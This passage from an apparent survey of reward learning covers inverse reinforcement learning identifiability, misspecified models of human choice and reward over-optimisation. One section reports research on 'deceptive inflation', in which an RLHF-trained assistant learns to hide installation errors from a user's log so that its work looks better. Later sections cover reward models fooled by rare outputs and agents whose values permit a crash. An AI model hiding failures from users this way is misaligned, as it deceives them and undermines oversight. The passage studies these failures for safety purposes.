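The behaviour rows assume that we know what the person would do in every state. Recorded trips show less, because they cover only the states the person can reach or chooses to visit. The first row also assumes that someone with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them, since otherwise the all-zero reward would again fit the behaviour.

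Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a count to show why behaviour never fully determines the reward. They study a closely related model, in which a person gets a bonus for keeping their choices random. With 8 states and 4 actions, there are 32 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 24 in all. The remaining 8 unknowns are the values of the 8 states. Cao and colleagues proved that we can choose these values freely and still find a reward that fits the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

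Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. Everything in the table is sufficient for that except noiseless comparisons, which may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. But a learning algorithm doesn't always find the best policy, and then the ranking of the others matters too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the whole ranking of policies. Optimal behaviour usually doesn't determine it. For example, a perfect demonstrator choosing among three routes takes the first whether the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 0 and 9.

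Noisy comparisons of fragments look powerful in the table because they determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has zero reward. If P is the probability that the person prefers the transition, the transition's reward is (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

Real raters don't usually get such questions. Christiano and colleagues showed them pairs of short clips, and if the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves every comparison unchanged. But the constant can change which behavior is best when the robot decides how long an episode lasts. Suppose each step is worth −1, and the robot can finish in four steps or six. The totals are −4 and −6, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to each step makes the totals 4 and 6, so the longer route is better. Asking a rater to compare the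 two complete routes would show which of these rewards fits the rater's preference.

Reward models for text have a similar unknown constant for each prompt, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the language model can't choose its prompts.

### Why mistakes can be informative

Noisy comparisons can determine more of the objective than noiseless ones because the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational rater's mistakes depends on how far apart the options are in value. Suppose three outcomes A, B and C are worth either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. A perfect rater ranks them C, B, A in both cases. But a robot choosing between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C should take the coin flip in the first case and B in the second.

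If A is worth 0, a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 prefers B to A 73% of the time when B is worth 1 and 99.99% of the time when B is worth 9, so the rater's choices distinguish the two cases. A perfect rater could also distinguish them by comparing lotteries. In some environments, comparing long fragments with short ones also helps, because it shows how many small rewards equal a large one.

This works only if the error rate falls in a known way as the gap grows. A rater who got one answer in ten wrong, however large the gap, would reveal only the order, just like a perfect rater. If the error rate depends on the gap but the machine uses the wrong formula, it will infer the wrong rewards from the frequencies.

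The amount of data needed is another obstacle. At β = 1, a rater makes about one mistake in 8,100 comparisons when the gap is 9, and about one in 22,000 when it is 10. Telling those gaps apart directly would take tens of thousands of comparisons of one pair. If there are outcomes in between, a machine can add up the smaller gaps and need fewer comparisons. Even so, the noisy rows of the table are upper limits on what anyone could learn, not forecasts for a normal dataset.

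### Where a written reward falls

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues don't cover inverse reward design, but we can work out where it fits from its likelihood. That likelihood depends on a candidate w for the true weights only through the products w · φ̃(w′), which give the value under w of the behaviour that each available proxy w′ produces in the training world. Adding the same amount to all these values doesn't change the likelihood. So even if Alice kept writing proxies for the same world forever, choosing afresh each time, we would learn only the differences in value between the behaviours that the available proxies produce.

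On her original grid, suppose every proxy leads either to the detour, with four dirt squares, or to the direct route, with two grass squares. The only thing her proxies can reveal is the difference

4 × (dirt weight) − 2 × (grass weight)

With her weights of −1 for dirt and −2.5 for grass, the difference is 1. It is also 1 with weights of −2 and −4.5, so no number of proxies could separate the two pairs. Suppose a new map has seven dirt squares on the detour and three grass squares on the direct route. The first pair gives −7 for the detour and −7.5 for the direct route, so the robot should take the detour. The second gives −14 and −13.5, so it should cross the grass. Neither map has lava, so the two pairs can lead to different routes even when only the proportions of familiar terrain change.

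Unlimited proxies therefore can't reveal more than unlimited Boltzmann-rational behaviour in the same world. That behaviour leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, and neither changes the difference in value between two policies there. Unlike optimal behaviour, proxies can show how much better the detour is than the direct route. But a perfect demonstrator's choice also rules out routes that no proxy would produce.

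Offering Alice smaller menus, as active IRD does, gets to these differences faster but doesn't add to them.

### When the dynamics change

Values that fit the same decisions in one environment can call for different decisions in another. In the ice example, Alice's decisions with the old wheels fit a bank worth 4 and a pond worth 0, but they also fit the reverse. Suppose the robot gets better wheels and now reaches the bank 90% of the time. Stepping onto the ice is then worth 3.6 under the first set of values and 0.4 under the second. Staying put is worth 1, so the robot should step onto the ice in the first case and stay put in the second.

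Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem says that the damage has no limit. Take any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any number we like for each state and action. There is always another reward that is a redistribution of the true one under the first dynamics, but whose average under the second equals our chosen number wherever the two dynamics differ. To make the ice worth −100 with the new wheels, for example, we solve two equations for the values of the bank and the pond:

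0.5 × bank + 0.5 × pond = 2

0.9 × bank + 0.1 × pond = −100

The solution is −125.5 for the bank and 129.5 for the pond. Equations like these always have a solution when the two probability distributions differ, so the learned reward is unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed. The theorem applies to any evidence we could compute from Q-values, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. By the derivation above, it also applies to IRD.

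Skalse and Abate proved that any difference in the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee. This often matters little in practice, because a small difference has a large effect only when rewards are enormous. If the new wheels reached the bank 51% of the time, the ice could be worth −100 only if the rewards for the two outcomes were −5,098 and 5,102. If we know that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the ice must be worth between 1.84 and 2.16 at 51%, so its value hardly changes. At 90%, the range is −4.4 to 8.4, so knowing the bound on rewards no longer helps much.

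Comparisons of trajectories avoid the problem in this example. If Alice watches one clip that ends on the bank and another that ends in the pond, she will pick the bank 98% of the time under the first reward and 2% under the second (with β = 1). When she sent the robot onto the ice, she chose before anyone knew where it would slide, but in a clip she sees the result. This is an advantage of preference-based learning over inverse methods, but only for results that someone has shown her.

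Many methods assume that a reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state. This rules out redistribution, but shaping can still cause errors when the environment changes. In the three-state example, the shaped reward gives 9 for heading to the middle only because the middle comes next. If that action led straight to the end on a new map, it would be worth 0 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped one. The direct route would still be worth 8, so the two rewards would favor different actions.

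A change in the discount factor can do the same. At γ = 0.5, the original reward makes the route through the middle worth 5, so the robot should go direct. The shaped reward still makes that route worth 9. Skalse and Abate proved that this failure, too, can follow from any change in γ, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

### What can narrow the gap

One remedy is to fix some rewards in advance. Economists, who have long inferred preferences from people's choices over time, usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For instance, researchers studying readers of serial fiction set the reward for giving up on the story to zero.

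That supplies the missing number for each state, but the choice has to be right. If we wrongly set the step from the middle to the end at 0, we get the shaped reward from the table, which fits all the behaviour at γ = 0.9 but fails at γ = 0.5. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations don't depend on the missing numbers, so it is worth checking which predictions do before assuming anything.

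Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues trained a network with one part for the reward and another to capture the shaping. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a policy from an ordinary imitation method failed completely, but a robot trained on their learned reward learned to crawl. Their proof requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state.

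The most direct remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. In the three-state example, seeing someone with γ = 0.5 take the direct route would rule out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if the reward depends only on state and action, two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can determine it up to a constant. If the reward also depends on the next state, an action with five possible next states has five unknown values, but two environments supply at most two equations for them.

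*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for any number of environments. It also shows that behaviour can't fully determine a reward that depends on something outside the person's control. For example, we can't learn how much Alice likes sunshine from the way she steers a robot, though by the test above the robot often doesn't need that information.

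The number of environments needed depends on who picks them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner free to invent any dynamics can learn as much of the reward as theory allows from a small, logarithmic number of experiments. More realistically, the learner has to choose from a fixed list. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case in two phases. The learner first observes the expert in each environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

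They proved that, after the first phase, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In an environment that isn't on the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals can cause additional loss. Reducing that loss requires a better list rather than more demonstrations.

In their tests, choosing made no difference when every environment revealed the same things. It helped most when some were much more unusual than others. After 100 demonstrations from such a list, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

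| How the learner picked environments | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| By information, with no first phase | 0.126 |
| By information, after the first phase | 0.136 |
| Each in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.244 |

The version with no first phase did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. On a list of 100 random mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. These are useful because an expert who wanders evenly around one shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. The tests used small simulated worlds with linear rewards, and the learner was given the simulated experts' level of randomness.

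Combining different kinds of evidence can also help. Skalse and colleagues proved that if each of two sources can distinguish some rewards that the other can't, using both narrows the possible rewards further than using either alone. They also point out that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so adding a second environment may help more than adding a second kind of feedback.

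When none of this is possible, the machine can still limit its losses. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) replace the yes-or-no test with the largest loss each option could have under any reward in the group. They then pick the option with the smallest such loss.

In the earlier lava example, crossing could score 8 less than the best route (if the penalty for lava is 10), and the detour could score at most 2 less (if lava is harmless). A robot that has to pick one route takes the detour. Unlike the worst-case planner in the Lavaland experiments, it needs no separate baseline, because it already compares each route with the best one under the same reward.

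The developer can also use the calculation to see how large a loss the missing evidence could cause. Lazzati and Metelli have an efficient algorithm only for judging how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a single proof-of-concept experiment, but the principle applies more widely. The robot can set off without knowing the value of lava if a possible loss of 2 is acceptable. Otherwise, someone has to show Alice a map with lava on it.

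## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Showing Alice a map with lava helps only if the robot knows how her choices relate to what she wants. The results so far assume that she is either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so any errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. Real people also make systematic errors, and the robot can't recognise these by watching for longer.

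*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is their reward function, and p is their planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

Suppose the machine already knows what Alice would do in every possible situation. Every reward function still fits, because for any R we can invent a planner that turns it into her policy. If she always takes the dirt detour, all of these pairs fit:

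| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Grass is bad | She avoids grass because she dislikes it |
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives this way regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
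| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | She hates every move she makes |
| Does the opposite of planning well | Grass is good | She loves grass and gets every choice backwards |

The last row also has a counterpart in the Boltzmann formula. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Data therefore cannot rule out the backwards Alice, and we exclude her by assuming that β is positive.

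Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Since every reward function fits Alice's behaviour, the machine can't rule out the one that makes its loss this large.

### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, we usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

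1. A program that generates a fitting pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to generate the person's policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The three pairs in the middle of the table take only a few lines of code once we have the policy. They are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. Turning the sensible pair into the backwards one takes two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

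The sensible pair is probably more complex than the three in the middle, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex but don't prove it, and the third step doesn't depend on it.

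The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. We could design a different language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the middle, but other contrived pairs would still qualify.

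The machine therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People share many of these, which is why we often agree that someone has acted against their own interests.

Their poker example shows how much the inferred reward depends on these assumptions. Alice has a very strong hand and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her reward function in one case is the negative of her reward function in the other.

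To find out whether a card player is trying to win money, we could watch her play a hand in which she knows her opponent Bob's cards. That would settle the question for most of us, but only because we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows. We could also examine how she makes her decisions, since someone who calculates odds from the cards is probably after the money. But to do that with a human brain, we would need to know what its internal states represent.

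Researchers have tried to replace the Boltzmann model with better ones. According to Skalse and Abate, some have used models that include known features of human choice, such as sensitivity to risk and a tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the model of behaviour from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but had significant practical difficulties.

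### How a small error in the model can matter

Even a good model of behaviour will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how far the inferred reward can be from the true one as a result. They measure this distance by comparing how the two reward functions rank policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the reverse ranking, and about 0.5 means the rankings are nearly unrelated.

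For Boltzmann-rational IRL, researchers have proved exactly which errors in the model of human choice are tolerable. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some reward function within ε of the true one.

An error in β meets this condition. If Alice's β is 2 and the machine assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as hers, which rank every policy the same way. An error in the discount factor doesn't meet it. In the earlier three-state example, a robot can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.91, but the machine assumes 0.9:

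| Step | True reward | A reward the machine could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 180.1 |
| Middle to end | 10 | −190 |
| Start to end | 8 | 8 |

For Alice, the route through the middle is worth 0.91 × 10 = 9.1, which is 1.1 more than the direct route. With the machine's discount factor, the inferred reward also values the middle route at 180.1 − 0.9 × 190 = 9.1, so it fits her behaviour perfectly. But with her actual discount factor, it gives 180.1 − 0.91 × 190 = 7.2, which makes the direct route look better.

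Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The cause is the potential shaping and redistribution that behaviour can't reveal, as it is when the discount factor or dynamics really change.

They also proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A person with β = 1 picks an option 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the alternative and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so a shift of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a reward function can be large in ways that don't affect behaviour.

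These are worst-case results. As with a change in the dynamics, a small error in the discount factor does serious damage only if some rewards are very large in magnitude, like the −190 in the table.

A larger error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward favour the wrong route even when rewards are modest. If Alice's discount factor is 0.7, she prefers the direct route by 1. A machine that assumes 0.9 could infer a reward that favours the middle route by 1 at her actual discount factor, even if every reward is between −10 and 10. Errors of this size are plausible, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Chan and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Skalse and Abate summarise, found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that improving the models reduced those errors.

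### Options the person never had

A machine that correctly models how someone chooses can also infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts was on the same shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

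Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the expensive pack being worth 1 more to the shopper than the other pack and to it being worth 1 less. With β = 1, one purchase of the expensive pack raises the probability that the shopper prefers it to 73%, and ten purchases raise it to 99.995%. If the robot knew that the shopper saw only one pack, the probability would stay at 50%.

In tests on four 20 × 20 grids with lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, while the robot wrongly assumed a different set. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot often did as well as if it had known the true set.

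The worst losses came when the person lacked the best route, and the person's actual options and the options the robot imagined each included routes missing from the other. The largest regret in this case was about ten times the largest regret for the most similar types of error. Alice's best available route may be the worst one in the set the robot imagines. The robot then treats her choice as a deliberate preference for the worst option and infers the opposite of what she wants.

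Some errors cancel out on average. If Alice would choose the same route from either set, swapping her actual set with the set the robot assumes she has turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. The error can still cause a loss in a particular case, because only one arrangement applies.

They also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. On that map, the only route that avoided lava altogether did not reach the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route that touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2.

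Inverse reward design (IRD) is open to the same mistake, because the robot has to assume which proxies Alice could have written. If she never thought of penalising noise, the lack of a noise penalty is not evidence that she doesn't mind it. The robot can detect the problem only when she does something outside the set it assumed. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default policy.

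### Judging results or judging decisions

In a comparison the options are on the screen, but the machine still has to know what the person is comparing. Preference-based methods usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, which is called its regret. For two clips ξ₁ and ξ₂, with S(ξ) for the total reward in a clip, the two models are

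Summed reward: P(ξ₁ beats ξ₂) = σ(S(ξ₁) − S(ξ₂))

Regret: P(ξ₁ beats ξ₂) = σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁))

If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

regret(ξ) = V\*(first state) − [S(ξ) + V\*(last state)]

V\* is the total reward still available from a state under the best policy. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. The regret model therefore predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

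When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues instead add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\* is the expected total from taking action a and then acting optimally. This ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket that was a bad bet has positive regret even if the ticket wins and the total reward is high.

If people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of all pairs of clips of a given length provably determine which policies are optimal. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so clips with only optimal actions rank above all others, and the ranking identifies those actions. This result holds even if people never make mistakes and the machine isn't given the discount factor.

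Summed reward has no such guarantee, because someone who judges by it and never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the totals. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10, with equal probability. The order of these totals is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is better on average only if the prize is more than 10. Someone who judges by regret would prefer both risky clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the reverse if it is 9.

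To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers for a game in which they drove a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the reward for each step. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving before they compared clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

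| Model | Average log loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the choices better, although neither model did much better than chance. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could also call two clips equal, and each tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model.

Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from subsets of the data. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, and without these it did worse than random driving. All of these results come from one small game with no randomness, so they are better evidence that the choice of model matters than that regret is the right model everywhere.

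Using the wrong model can sometimes be harmless. If people choose by regret and nothing is left to chance, a machine that assumes summed rewards can fit their choices perfectly with

r(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term, so it has the same best policy as the true reward on the same map, but it may fail on a new map.

The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well. Computing regret also requires solving the task for every candidate reward, so Knox and colleagues used an approximation. The two models agree, however, when the task involves no chance and both clips start in the same state and run to the end. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, so the choice between the models matters more for clips that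 stop partway through a task.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

A rater's choice can also mislead because the rater doesn't know what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees some observations, forms a belief about what they mean, and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater and trains the policy to look good.

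In one example, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid an error.

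| What the assistant does | True expected value | Expected value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

RLHF trains this assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a policy looks better to the user than the truly best policy, and the user overestimates it more than they overestimate the best one. The assistant would stop hiding errors only if the user believed that more than two thirds of empty logs came from hidden errors.

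Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 6. By default it leaves the log empty, while a detailed log would waste some of the user's attention and reduce the value by 2. If the user thinks there is only a 50% chance that an empty log means success, they will value the installation at 3 with an empty log and 4 with a detailed one. The assistant learns to produce the detailed log, although the empty one is better by 2. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to stop the user from underestimating it.

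They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF picks has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. Compared with the best policy, then, either the overestimate of its value is larger or the underestimate is smaller. The result also covers direct preference optimisation. It wouldn't apply to a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, because such a rater could judge the policy correctly without seeing anything.

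One fix is to include the rater's beliefs in the model of their choices. In four tests with a simulated rater, standard training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons in that test didn't fully determine the objective.

The repair can still fail, as in the first installation example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so comparisons can't show how much the user values each kind of success separately, and the learned reward could still favour hiding. Without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But a developer would still have to find out what each rater believes, and in a complex task people don't form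 beliefs about everything that happened.

Developers could instead combine a few expensive evaluations, in which the rater sees everything, with many cheap ones, in which the rater sees only part. They could also let raters ask the model about what it did, but this only works if the model's answers are reliable.

### People who are still learning

Sometimes people don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches a person learn by trial and error. The machine sees the person's actions but not the rewards. A film recommender is in this position when a user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best.

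A weak starting assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they miss per choice, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The machine can then learn which action is best by assuming it is the last one the person took. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the person's.

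The machine can't learn much more than that. Suppose the user watches thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else. We would see this if thrillers were worth 1 and everything else 0, but also if every genre were equally good. Any estimate of the rewards must be wrong by at least some fixed amount in at least one of these cases, and more data doesn't help. Therefore no method can guarantee that its average error shrinks to zero for every no-regret learner, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved. They also proved this when error is measured by comparing the Boltzmann-rational policies that the estimated and true rewards would produce.

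The user in this proof doesn't learn anything, because their first choice is already the best one. The impossibility therefore comes from the old problem that perfect choices don't reveal how the alternatives compare. Watching someone learn doesn't necessarily solve that problem.

More is possible if the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate. If the machine knows β, it can count how often they take each action and use

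estimated reward of action a = (1/β) × log(frequency of a) + a constant

Suppose thrillers, comedies and horror films are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a user with β = 1. The user starts by watching ten films of each genre. After that, they know their own tastes and watch the genres about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The true gap in value between thrillers and horror is 2, but the estimate from the expected counts is about 1.2 after 100 films in total and about 1.9 after 1,000.

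Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, with this method, if the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the machine's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks to zero. Estimates improve slowly for actions the person rarely takes. They proved a similar result for tasks with many states, but it is still a conjecture that some method can do equally well on their policy-based measure. They also point out that real people may never estimate their rewards accurately enough to become perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

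### Which errors affect which methods

| Error | Inverse methods | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong idea of what counts as a mistake | No amount of behaviour corrects it | No number of answers corrects it, but developers can include pairs with an agreed answer |
| Wrong discount factor | Can badly distort the rewards along a route | Can do the same when people compare whole routes, but has no effect when one score covers a whole response |
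| Wrong choice set | A serious risk, because the machine has to imagine the options | A smaller risk, because the options are on the screen, though a rater may overlook part of one |
| Summed reward assumed instead of regret | Rarely an issue, because Boltzmann-rational IRL already values an action by what can follow it | Changes what people's choices between unfinished clips mean |
| Person sees only part of the outcome | Their behaviour reflects mistaken beliefs | The policy learns to produce outcomes that look better than they are |
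| Person is still learning | Early behaviour looks like a settled preference | Early answers do too, but developers can ask the same question again later |

Developers have more control over comparisons because they choose the questions. Knox and colleagues, for example, discarded the answers of anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. They made the normative assumption in advance that no one who understood the game could want this, so they treated the answer as a mistake rather than a preference.

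This control helps less when raters can't see the whole outcome. If Alice demonstrates a route while mistaken about what lies ahead, her mistake is in the data before training starts, and the robot's later behaviour can't make it worse. A designer who keeps revising a proxy until the robot's behaviour looks right runs a greater risk, because she may settle on a proxy whose faults she can't see. The risk is greatest when a policy trains on a rater's comparisons, because the policy can learn to produce more of the outcomes the rater misjudges.

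## What happens when a learned or written objective is optimised hard?

A policy can come to favour outputs that look better than they are even when raters see everything, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. Suppose a reward model scores five responses to a prompt:

| Response | True value | Scoring error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
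| C | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The errors average zero, but C gets the highest score because of its error. It scores 3 but is worth 1, the average value of the five, so picking the top score here is no better than picking at random.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero,

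expected true value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score overstates the response's value, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 exactly right, and their true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining response fools it, scoring 10 although it is worth −3. A developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

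| Responses sampled | Chance that at least one fools the reward model | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

The winner's average score rises with each row of the table, but its true value rises and then collapses. This is over-optimisation, and ordinary testing would give little warning of it because the reward model is right 99.9% of the time.

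### Attributes that the objective leaves out

An objective can also be correct about everything it includes and still lead to a bad outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the last two are hard to measure, so the system's proxy objective is the sum of the first two. The paper models limited attention by capping the sum of the four squared values at 100.

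Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14, so designers who checked early would conclude that the proxy was working.

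Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that something like this happens with every incomplete proxy, whatever the optimisation algorithm, under these conditions:

- People's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of utility we name. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in one attribute eventually costs more than it is worth.
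- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Utility then ends up at or below whatever level we named. The size of the loss depends on the third condition. In the example above, the floor at zero limits the loss to about 2.

The theorem covers only proxies that ignore some attribute completely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite this objection from Neth, who suggests also studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people want. They themselves also consider an agent that agrees with people about almost every outcome. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

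| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

A powerful enough agent with these values will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that in any finite world where people consider no outcome perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, a single disagreement is enough for such a disastrous set of values to exist. These values can therefore pass a test of average agreement, but the proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce them.

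### Measuring over-optimisation

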